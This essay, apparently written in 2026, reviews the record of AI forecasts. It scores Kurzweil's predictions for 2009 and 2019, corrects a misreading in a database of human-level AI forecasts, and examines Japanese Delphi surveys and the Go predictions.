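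The case against him is that he went beyond predicting that learning would win and proposed copying the brain. Engineers designed the structure of the networks that succeeded and took the learning rule from calculus, rather than copying the brain or evolving the networks. These networks learned mainly from text, while he wanted cameras, microphones and robot limbs. He also allowed that getting the cortical structure right might take a lot of coding by hand, which is the kind of work that Sutton warns against. Anyone who used his paper in 1997 to decide which research to fund would have passed over the method that worked.

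Artificial neurons are only slightly like the real ones they are modelled on, so the resemblance is a weak reason for him to claim it. *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), a page of notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, compares calling neural nets realistic to saying that cars are better models of animal movement than bicycles because they touch the ground in four places.

It makes sense to count language models as bottom-up, even though they learn from trillions of words written by people, which contain far more human knowledge than Cyc ever did. Those people were mostly writing for one another, and nobody had to turn what they knew into rules for a machine, which was the expensive part of Cyc. Companies also pay people to write further examples and rate the models' answers, and it makes sense to treat that work as a modest top-down addition.

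The bottom-up forecasters were therefore right that AI software would be learned rather than written by hand, when many experienced researchers still favoured the hand-written approach. But that question had only two main answers, and the forecasters were wrong about which kind of learning would work, which mattered more for their dates. Bostrom tied his software forecast to progress in neuroscience, but the method he needed, backpropagation, already existed in 1997. It still required faster computers, which he forecast quite well, and a supply of text and pictures, which he did not discuss.

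## Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, scored statement by statement

Bostrom and Moravec made too few dated forecasts for anyone to calculate a success rate, but Kurzweil made hundreds. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in the present tense. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, divided these descriptions into 277 statements and recruited volunteers to judge their accuracy. Their marks for 2009 were split about evenly between right and wrong, but most of those for 2019 were negative.

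### What the judges decided

Armstrong described the later exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). He sent each volunteer the 105 statements about 2019 in random order and asked for a mark from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Volunteers were to judge whether each statement was true in 2019 itself, ignoring the effects of the pandemic. The 34 who returned marks made 3,078 judgements, about 29 for each statement, and 24 of them marked every statement.

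| Mark | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

These percentages are shares of judgements, so the 12% for 2019 is not the share of statements that came true. Averaging the marks for each statement puts only three of the 105 (3%) nearer to "true" than to "weakly true", and gives 32 an average of 4.5 or worse. But 3% is not a fair success rate either, because an average below 1.5 requires nearly all the judges to agree, and averaging therefore moves statements away from both ends of the scale.

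Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of each statement's marks. It is 0 if all judges agree, about 1.4 if they spread evenly over the five marks, and 2 if half say true and half say false. The average was 0.97, which he called a medium level of agreement. The percentages in the table give a standard deviation of about 1.5 for all the marks together. The corresponding variances are 0.94 and 2.1, so more than two-fifths of the variation comes from judges disagreeing about the same statement.

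The judges agreed completely on five statements and called all of them false. All five concern virtual reality or similar ways of simulating presence somewhere else, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through eyewear, and a simulated sense of touch that is "widely available and fully convincing". Kurzweil wrote many sentences about this technology, so one mistake produced many false statements. A correct idea described at the same length would have produced just as many true ones, so the 105 statements are far from independent tests.

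The statement with the best average score, 1.3, was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." Next, at 1.4, was a statement that people would use near-unbreakable encryption but that privacy would remain a major issue, with almost everyone's every move stored in a database. Armstrong defended both as less obvious in 1999 than they look now. The privacy statement deserves that credit, but the underclass statement is only a prediction that an old problem would persist, so it doesn't support Kurzweil's method of extending exponential trends in technology and working out their effects on daily life.

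The judges disagreed most (standard deviation 1.7) about whether computers were so widespread that a student not having one was rarely an issue. They also split over whether electronic devices had "fully replaced" spinning discs. Armstrong thought that claim was simply false, and data centres still use hard discs.

### The 2009 predictions and Kurzweil's own marks

The earlier exercise covered 172 statements. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that nine volunteers made 531 judgements, rating statements true or weakly true in 42% of them and false or weakly false in 46%. Each statement received only about three judgements on average, and one volunteer, who judged all 172, made a third of the total. Giving each volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result.

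Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 scored better than those for 2019 partly because the scoring was more lenient. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong told the judges to count a prediction as true if it came true by 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many ideas into a ten-year format. The judges of the 2019 predictions allowed no extra time. The drop from 42% to 24% therefore overstates how much less accurate Kurzweil was at the longer range, though the two extra years are unlikely to explain all of it.

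A second group, recruited through a volunteering website called Youtopia, judged the 2009 predictions more harshly. Armstrong's companion post of results, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports that 30% of their marks were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to mark. They were also not told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, so some may have marked down a true sentence because it stood in a false paragraph. Armstrong and his co-authors gave this group less weight.

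Kurzweil's own marks were far higher than either group's. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 entirely correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a few years. He thought three were partly correct, two were about ten years early and one, which he had meant as a joke, was wrong. The entirely and essentially correct predictions add up to 102 of 108, or 94%. He later gave himself 127 of 147, or 86%.

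### Why the scores are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil counted 108, then 147. Armstrong first counted 63 paragraphs and later split the material into 172 statements. One pair of statements says that intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads are still mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, and pointed out that this gives Kurzweil one out of two. The second statement required nothing to change, and the pair would score zero if counted as a single prediction.

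Some of the statements were hardly predictions. In one, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. More than 46% of the judges chose "cannot decide", the highest share for any statement. Readers objected that anatomists had known this for at least a century, and that Kurzweil had probably included it to introduce the next sentence. Armstrong replied that he had included everything phrased as a prediction, without judging whether it was trivial.

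Vague wording accounts for more of the gap. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and he later maintained that they were. IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that forecast such chips would reach only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil also defended his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses by saying that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. Armstrong told his judges to give no benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

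Armstrong's rule is better, because interpreting a prediction loosely enough to make it true can also make it trivial. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant that people would carry small devices that did a computer's work, it was already true when he spoke, since smartphones had been on sale for years.

Scores differ most for statements with several parts. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would be "available in a wide range of sizes and shapes" and "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". The first part was true by 2011, but the second was false in the ordinary sense of "commonly", although a few such devices existed.

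| Scoring rule | Sizes and shapes | Clothing and jewellery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole statement must be true | True | False | 0 of 1 |
| Each part counts separately | True | False | 1 of 2 |
| A part is true if any examples exist | True | True | 2 of 2 |

The same statement can score 0%, 50% or 100% depending on the scoring rule, even when markers agree on the facts. The gap between strict and lenient scores widens as statements get longer. If each part has an independent one-in-two chance of being right, then on average half of all parts will be right, but only one in eight three-part statements will be entirely right. A similar gap appeared when Armstrong, before recruiting any judges, marked ten randomly chosen paragraphs of Kurzweil's and found five true to some extent. Another reader, who required every part to be basically right, scored the same ten at 10 to 20%.

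Kurzweil's scores of 94% and 86% therefore depend on rules that no sceptical reader would accept. Armstrong and his co-authors thought the 42% was impressive for such specific predictions and that it supported Kurzweil's model of continuing exponential trends. But a forecaster who marks himself so generously is not learning from his mistakes, so they advised paying more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his judgement.

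### Kurzweil compared with other forecasters

It is hard to say whether 42% is impressive, because nobody else made a matching set of predictions in 1999. A specific prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed, so 50% is the wrong standard. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several controls, including showing some judges each statement with its meaning reversed, to test how readily they agree with anything. Another suggestion was to score a 1998 book of predictions by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. McMoneagle expected an ordinary computer of 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory, which was far too little, so Kurzweil would probably have scored better on hardware at least.

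Stricter marking lowers futurists' scores. A software engineer who graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions for dates up to 2019, and accepted only what was true as written, passed 4 of 59 (7%). By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil sometimes lost marks because the list summarised his predictions. For example, it merged the privacy statement, which Armstrong's judges rated so highly, with a claim that cameras monitor public places everywhere and record all actions permanently, and the engineer failed the whole item. Arb Research, a consultancy, marked old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein as right, wrong or ambiguous, and all three did much better than Kurzweil did under the engineer's marking. But Arb found that their predictions were usually very vague and almost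 never named a year and a measurable result, so the comparison is unfair to Kurzweil, who often named a year. Judges also disagree about less colourful forecasts. Open Philanthropy describes a panel that marked an older list of technology forecasts for 2000, and its members differed greatly over how many had come true.

### The bottom-up predictions

Two of the statements for 2019 concern the methods this group of forecasters favoured. Kurzweil predicted that most computation would go to massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms. He also expected that neural networks would normally be wired by a "genetic evolutionary algorithm" modelled on the growing brain, where, he said, connections form and then compete to survive. Neither statement is among the five that all the judges called false, so at least one judge gave each some credit.

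The first statement was false in 2019, when AI chips were a small part of the world's computing power. It is probably true now if "computes" means operations. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the world's AI chips can perform about 1.5 × 10²² operations per second. Five billion phones and two billion personal computers could perform about as many, at a guessed average of 2 × 10¹² each, but they are idle most of the day, while AI chips are usually busy. Measured by hours of processor time, the statement is still false, because most processors run ordinary programs. Operations are the fairer unit, since Kurzweil wrote about calculations throughout the book.

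Genetic algorithms use a negligible share of that computing. This does not matter if the two methods only have to exceed half between them, but the statement fails if both have to be important. The strict engineer rejected even a milder version, that both were "in wide use", because the word "and" requires both to be. In 2020 a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* was more generous and argued that most people in 1999 would have dismissed even the part about neural networks. "Weakly true" is a reasonable mark for 2026, because neural networks became the dominant method and genetic algorithms did not.

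The statement about wiring was false in 2019 and is false now, since engineers design the layout and backpropagation sets the weights. The closest research to what Kurzweil described uses evolution to choose a network's layout. Google researchers evolved a successful image-recognition network called AmoebaNet this way in 2018, but they still trained its weights by backpropagation, and the approach never became standard. Kurzweil specified a genetic procedure, so ordinary training doesn't satisfy the prediction, even if it could loosely be called a contest between connections.

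He also predicted that engineers would apply what brain scans revealed about the brain's algorithms to the design of neural networks. Very little of today's neural network design came from brain scans. Much like Bostrom, Kurzweil did well at predicting how much computing neural networks would use and badly at predicting where their design would come from.

### Was he right but ten years early?

Some of Kurzweil's readers thought that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, he might be ten years early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Both explanations fit the 2009 predictions, but they give different dates for the 2019 predictions, which would come true in 2029 under the first and 2039 under the second. A reader who proposed this test in 2020 gave the first explanation a 15% chance and the second 25%. Armstrong expected a mixture of right,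 premature and wrong predictions rather than either pattern.

By December 2026, seven of the ten years have passed. The predictions below are a selection, so they do not give an overall success rate, but they show which kinds of prediction have changed status.

| Prediction for 2019 | In 2019 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most computing goes to neural networks and genetic algorithms | False | Weakly true |
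| Computers make their own art and music in every field | Weakly false | True |
| People begin to have deep relationships with automated personalities | Weakly true | True |
| People routinely use translating machines in conversation | Weakly true | True |
| Computers do most of the driving | False | False |
| Circuits made of carbon nanotubes are common | False | False |
| Spinning discs have disappeared | False | False |
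| Convincing simulated touch is widely available | False | False |
| Paper books are almost obsolete | False | False |

The four predictions that improved are all about software. Most of the others depend on new materials, new devices or a change in what people like to use. The 2020 commenter had already noted that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Driving is a partial exception, since it is largely a software problem. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but replacing most of the world's cars would take many years even if the software were perfect.

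This division is tentative. Another reader looked for groups of statements that the judges had marked alike in 2019 and found no dominant pattern. The strongest factor explained only 14% of the variation. But few of the software predictions had come true by then, which would have made the split harder to see.

A fixed delay also makes sense only if predictions stay true once they come true. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote. Both predictions came true in many countries in 2020 because of the pandemic, then became false again when schools and offices reopened. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person.

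Other predictions would have been wrong even with a later date, because events took a different course. Kurzweil thought cars would drive themselves by communicating with sensors along intelligent roads. Today's driverless cars carry their own sensors and computers and use ordinary roads, so someone who invested in roadside equipment would have lost money even after allowing ten more years for his prediction.

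These corrections give different dates for his best-known forecast, human-level intelligence by 2029. A ten-year delay would move it to 2039, while progress at half the speed he expected, counted from 1999, would move it to 2059. Neither correction has much support, because several software predictions came true within seven years of their 2019 deadline, while nanotube circuits and simulated touch are hardly closer than they were then. Human-level intelligence without a body depends mostly on software, and his software predictions were the least late.

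## Collections of predictions and what their statistics can show

Most forecasters other than Kurzweil published only one or two dates for human-level AI, so researchers have pooled dates from many people to look for patterns. The best-known collection began at the Singularity Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies AI timelines, the institute commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather the data. Wang and Potter found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

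Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, concluded from the 95 dates that experts disagreed widely with one another and that both experts and non-experts most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Their other main conclusion, that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, turned out to rest on a mistake.

### How a statement became a date

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if someone gave one. When people had predicted only superintelligence or only partial AI, he used their dates unchanged, because the collection had about equal numbers of each.

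Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, since they can mean a deadline or a range. Vinge used almost those words in 1993. His forecast date is 2023 if they mean a deadline, but 2008 if they mean a range and the midpoint is used, which turns a 30-year forecast into a 15-year one. Using the midpoint can also turn "within forty years" into 20 years, which is in the middle of the most popular band, so this rule may have created part of the peak.

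Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the 95 forecasts as expert. Of these, 21 (34%) predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, as did 13 (39%) of the other 33. Experts commonly differed by fifty years, and seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. Many of these forecasts must be badly wrong, whatever the right date is, because when two forecasts are fifty years apart, at least one is off by 25 years or more.

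Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because of psychological research on expertise. Experts do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. They also thought steady work, such as the yearly improvement of chips, was much easier to predict than an insight. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. They took the problem's age as a sign that nobody was about to solve it.

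They listed Bostrom's 1998 paper among AI forecasts based on computer speed, and objected that such forecasts work only if no new insight is needed. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who separately predicted when the neuroscience would be ready.

They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the law.

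### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the database had no column showing who was an expert. It had eight columns on how each person had arrived at a date, for example by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The last seems to have meant that the forecast rested on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether the forecaster was that expert or a layperson relying on the expert.

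Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this column as a list of experts. The label was on 62 forecasts, the same number as their experts, and Sotala agreed that this was probably what had happened. Moravec, Kurzweil and three others were therefore classed as experts on one occasion and non-experts on another. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

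The comparison showed that forecasts based on unexplained expert opinion look much like the rest. Grace did not find this surprising, since Kurzweil predicts about the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by profession. AGI researchers are those who work directly on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
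|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers look similar to futurists, and the "others" were the most cautious, but the groups are small. The smallest group sizes that would produce these percentages are 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, which combined also reproduce the bottom row. If those are the real sizes, the 13% in the fourth row is one forecast, and the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is seven of 13 against six of 22. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

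The correction removes the evidence that experts know no more than anyone else, but it does not prove that they know more. It also suggests that people's predicted dates depend on which part of the field they work in. People who expect human-level AI soon have a good reason to research it, so AGI researchers' early dates may reflect who joins that field rather than what they learn there.

### Always twenty years away?

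The other two conclusions still hold, since the disagreement doesn't depend on who counts as an expert and every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

Muehlhauser traced three forecasts by the British mathematician I. J. Good that show the pattern in one person. In 1959 Good guessed about 20 years, in 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date moved about 15 years later between the first forecast and the last, but the wait changed little, from 20 years to 16 and then 24.

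AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a forecast and the predicted number of years until AI across the whole collection. If all the forecasters had agreed on one fixed date, the correlation would have been −1, because the wait would have shrunk by a year every year. A correlation near zero is consistent with forecasters predicting later dates as time passes, but this is weak evidence because most of the forecasts come from the decade or two before the collection was made.

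Armstrong and Sotala thought recent forecasts might share the faults of earlier ones, because the 15 that had already failed showed the same peak in predicted waiting time. But nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so those 15 were all the forecasts whose dates had passed. Their similarity to the rest shows that people in different decades predicted similar waits, which is little evidence about whether the later forecasts will fail.

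If human-level AI is possible, people who keep predicting it within twenty years will eventually be right. A forecast made in 1970 for 1990 was wrong, but one made in 2010 for 2030 looks much more plausible now than it did then. The 2010 forecaster may still have had no better reasons than the 1970 one.

### Who gets into a collection

Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same database by source. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by the circle of 1990s futurists and 23 by people the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He listed 29 "other" forecasts, which would bring the total to 75. The correct number of "other" forecasts is probably 19, because he also wrote that the first three groups make up about 70% of the collection, and 46 of 65 is 71%.

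Nearly two-thirds of the forecasts therefore come from one circle of friends and one series of interviews. Both had links to the people who paid for the search. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and Yudkowsky belonged to the 1990s circle. Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. Muehlhauser also found several suitable forecasts that the collection had missed, and often found that second-hand reports differed from the original text.

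The collection is also small. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, six years later, so the collection's 95 are about 7% of that total.

The main problem is that optimists have more reason to publish, and a larger collection would not fix it. If researchers who expect AI soon are much more likely to write down a date, even a large collection will overrepresent them.

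| Expected wait | Researchers | Share who publish | Published dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20 | 1 in 2 | 10 |
| 50 years | 40 | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| 100 years | 40 | 1 in 20 | 2 |

The median researcher expects AI in 50 years, but the median published forecast puts it 20 years away. Only a fifth of the researchers expect AI within 20 years, yet they wrote ten of the 16 published forecasts. A collector who finds all 16 will still get the wrong idea of what the field thinks, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake. Ten times as many researchers with the same publishing habits would produce the same published median. Anyone who knew the publishing rates could correct for them, but there is no record of how many researchers didn't publish.

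The numbers in the example are invented. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that publicly stated predictions are less than a decade more optimistic than predictions would be if everyone's view were recorded. It estimates that asking a group selected for optimism, such as AGI researchers, makes predictions around two decades more optimistic.

Only one survey, from 1972, can be compared with published forecasts from the same period. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, who worked in or near AI, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. All six pre-1980 forecasts in the collection expected a shorter wait than the survey's median. The field was more cautious than its published forecasts suggest, as we would expect from the example.

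The survey's forecasts were also fairly accurate. No machine had reached the adult human level by 2022, so the first two groups were wrong, but the largest group correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005. The statistics therefore leave out almost all of the many researchers who, according to Moravec, scoffed at his dates in the 1990s. Readers can't tell from the collection whether Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates were twenty or a hundred years earlier than their colleagues' dates. Armstrong, Sotala and Muehlhauser also didn't sort forecasters by how they expected AI to be built, so their figures can't show whether believers in bottom-up methods gave better dates.

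### What Japanese experts expected in 1991

The best substitute for the missing surveys comes from the Japanese government, which has asked experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992), from the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), reports the answers 2,385 experts gave in 1991 on 1,149 topics. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The forecast for each topic is the median year the experts gave.

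None of the topics that mention AI is about human-level AI. But several cover brain-like computers and knowledge of the brain, which Bostrom's forecast depended on.

| Topic | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computers faster than 10¹³ operations per second in practical use | 2004 | Early: Japan's Earth Simulator passed this in 2002 |
| Telephones that interpret between Japanese and English in real time | 2008 | Close: limited prototypes before then and a public service in 2012 |
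| Human memory, recognition and learning explained well enough to use in computing | 2010 | Not met |
| Neuro-computers with new logical structures based on advanced brain functions | 2010 | Doubtful: spiking chips copy nerve cells, not advanced functions |
| An artificial brain of about 10,000 cells, based on knowledge of the brain's wiring | 2017 | Disputable |
| The brain's logical reasoning explained | 2020 | Not met |

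The results in the last column are generous, because NISTEP counted a topic as realised only when it happened in Japan. However, "development" of a machine required only a first prototype, which makes the forecasts for the telephone and the artificial brain easier to meet.

Bostrom's "wild guess" of about 2012 for enough neuroscience was almost the same as the median of 2010 that a large group of Japanese specialists had given for a very similar goal in a survey six years earlier, so he was no more optimistic than they were. Both he and the survey were accurate about computing speed but too early about the brain.

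De Garis, who also worked in Japan, looks far more extreme by this standard. He set a deadline of 2001 for a billion artificial neurons, while the experts expected ten thousand by 2017. Their forecast was for something harder, though, because their artificial brain had to follow the real wiring. Whether anyone has built one depends on how the forecast is interpreted. Markram's simulated rat cortex was large enough, but its connections were generated from rules rather than a complete wiring map. The fruit-fly model used such a map, but a fly has no cerebral cortex.

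In one case AI engineers helped biologists, whereas these experts and Bostrom had expected biologists to help the engineers by explaining learning. The survey gave 2003 as the date for a method of predicting a protein's shape from its amino acids. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely achieved this in 2020 with a neural network trained by backpropagation, a learning method the engineers had not got from biologists.

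### How far to trust a panel

A Delphi survey misses fewer pessimists than a collection of published predictions, because its organisers also ask people who would never have published a date. But NISTEP put the neuro-computer topic in its life-science questionnaire, so most of the 181 people who returned it were not computer engineers. NISTEP also counted people who knew about a topic only from newspapers, unless they said they had no expertise at all. The questionnaire stopped at 2020, so a median of 2020 for logical reasoning means that about half of those who gave an answer expected it after 2020, if at all.

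Germany's research ministry put nearly the same questions to German experts and published the answers in 1993. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) compared the two countries' answers on 1,146 topics. Kuwahara and colleagues warned that specialists involved in a development tend to be optimistic about it, and that the survey's second round pushes people towards the majority view. Agreement within a panel is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who never saw one another's answers.

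Their comparison also gives some idea of how much the choice of experts matters, because life scientists and medical experts happened to answer the same question, which was when doctors would be able to prevent cancer from spreading. In Japan, the life scientists predicted 2007 and the medical experts 2011. In Germany, the two groups differed by one year. Kuwahara and colleagues suggested that doctors who had to apply such methods had become more disillusioned than laboratory researchers. If the same holds for AI, a panel of robot builders might give later dates than a panel of theorists.

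The four fields they examined most closely were tiny structures, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and renewable energy. AI was not among them, although four of the ten topics that Japanese experts rated most important were about computing. German experts gave three of those four less weight. The two countries wrote a follow-up survey together, and 14 of its 132 topics were about AI, according to NISTEP.

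### Later checks

Japanese researchers have reviewed the old surveys several times. By 1991, 28% of the topics from the first survey, held in 1971, had fully come true and another 36% had partly come true. Among the information technology topics, 42% had fully come true.

The topics from 1991 have a weaker record. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Institute for Future Technology, which helped to run the surveys, reports that about 20 years later 10% had come true, 58% had partly come true and 32% had not. The experts had expected 80% of all topics to come true between 2001 and 2010, so most were due by then. As with Kurzweil's predictions, the success rate depends on how one counts partial successes, and ranges from 10% if they are excluded to 68% if they are included.

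The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and early 2000s, including topics from 1991 that had not come true by the previous check. About 70% had come true at least in part. This figure covers all fields, and there seems to be no published score for the topics on AI and neural computers alone.

*生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025) traces the AI topics through all the surveys but does not score them. Its search for the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence" would miss a topic that mentions only neuro-computers. The 1992 report had 14 matches, including an AI that imitates the brain's thinking, a hybrid of chips and living cells, and an AI tutor with a veteran teacher's knowledge. The number fell to ten in the next survey, then five, then one. The 2010 survey, two years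 before AlexNet, had none. The 2025 survey had 44, including a general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists.

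## Caution among researchers, and forecasts that proved too late

The computer scientists who thought in 1972 that human-level AI would take more than fifty years were right. But over the last decade, cautious forecasts about AI software have mostly been too late, while cautious forecasts about robots have held up.

### Where the wariness came from

The founders of the field had hoped for quick success. Muehlhauser cites Moravec's claim that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected people to largely solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". Some early researchers believed a program that mastered chess would reveal the core of human intelligence.

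The field's reputation for wild promises was partly undeserved. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser distrusts the article. Its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and thought a robot that had trouble moving down a straight corridor was almost ready to explore the Moon.

By the mid-1970s researchers had found that methods that worked on small, tidy problems failed on larger ones. In 1977 McCarthy estimated that success would take five to 500 years. He thought the field first needed conceptual breakthroughs, and asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He showed caution by giving a wide range rather than a later date, which made his forecast almost impossible to refute but also hard to plan around.

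Drew McDermott, who moderated the 1984 panel on the "AI winter", described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. The AI industry was booming at the time, and grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. The panel's warning proved sound when the market collapsed a few years later, but it concerned money and reputation and didn't imply a date for human-level AI.

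Other sceptics were judging particular methods. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI techniques of the day in 1965, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely correct. But someone can know that a method will fail without knowing when a better one will be found. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected no spectacular results from neural networks for a decade or two, and he was right. He also warned that forecasts are usually "far too conservative", because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

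### Two forecasts about Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explains why people who knew the game were so pessimistic. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a Go player about 200. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering

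35⁴ ≈ 1.5 million positions in chess, but 200⁴ = 1.6 billion in Go.

Even with the usual shortcuts, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half per move to look as far ahead in Go as chess programs did. It would also have struggled to judge the positions it reached. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces, but in Go the strength of a group of stones depends on patterns that experts recognise and can't easily turn into rules. The engineer David Fotland had given his program some 1,100 patterns, yet Hut thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat any existing program after a few months of learning the game.

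DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, described this as a milestone reached a decade early. It came less than nineteen years after Hut's forecast of a hundred years. In an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, the Times reporter described his 1997 piece as being about why humans would long remain the champions.

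Hut was a fan of the game, not an AI researcher, and he hedged his forecast with "may". The programmers in the article gave good reasons for pessimism, since Go did turn out to need pattern recognition. But they wrongly assumed that people would have to write the patterns into the program. AlphaGo's neural networks learned these patterns from human games and from playing against themselves.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, came much closer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that engineers could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years, using brute force. Looking 12 moves ahead with 200 choices each time gives 200¹², or about 4 × 10²⁷ positions. Hsu wanted to use two methods of pruning, which skip lines of play that are unlikely to matter. Together they reduce the effective number of choices to about its fourth root, so the search shrinks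 to

(⁴√200)¹² = 200³ = 8 million positions.

Evaluating each of those positions might take up to a million further steps, or 8 × 10¹² steps in all. Hsu calculated that a 2017 machine could search more than 10¹⁴ positions a second, which would leave plenty of time.

Hsu's forecast came true a year before his deadline, but not through the brute-force search he had recommended. AlphaGo combined search with learned judgement and examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

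### Rodney Brooks, from Cog to dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been both optimistic and cautious about AI. In 1993 he began work at MIT on Cog, a humanlike robot with a head, arms and torso but no legs. His group hoped it would develop intelligence as a baby does, by handling objects and dealing with people. Cog could follow moving things with its eyes, reach for what it saw and turn a crank. It never came near a child's understanding, and the group had stopped developing it by 2003.

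On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up pretty well, though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Later that year he marked seven more before their dates arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The verdicts in the table take account of his but sometimes differ.

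| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right: the leading company aimed for ten cities in 2026 |
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | Not before 2032 | Too late, unless remote helpers disqualify today's services |
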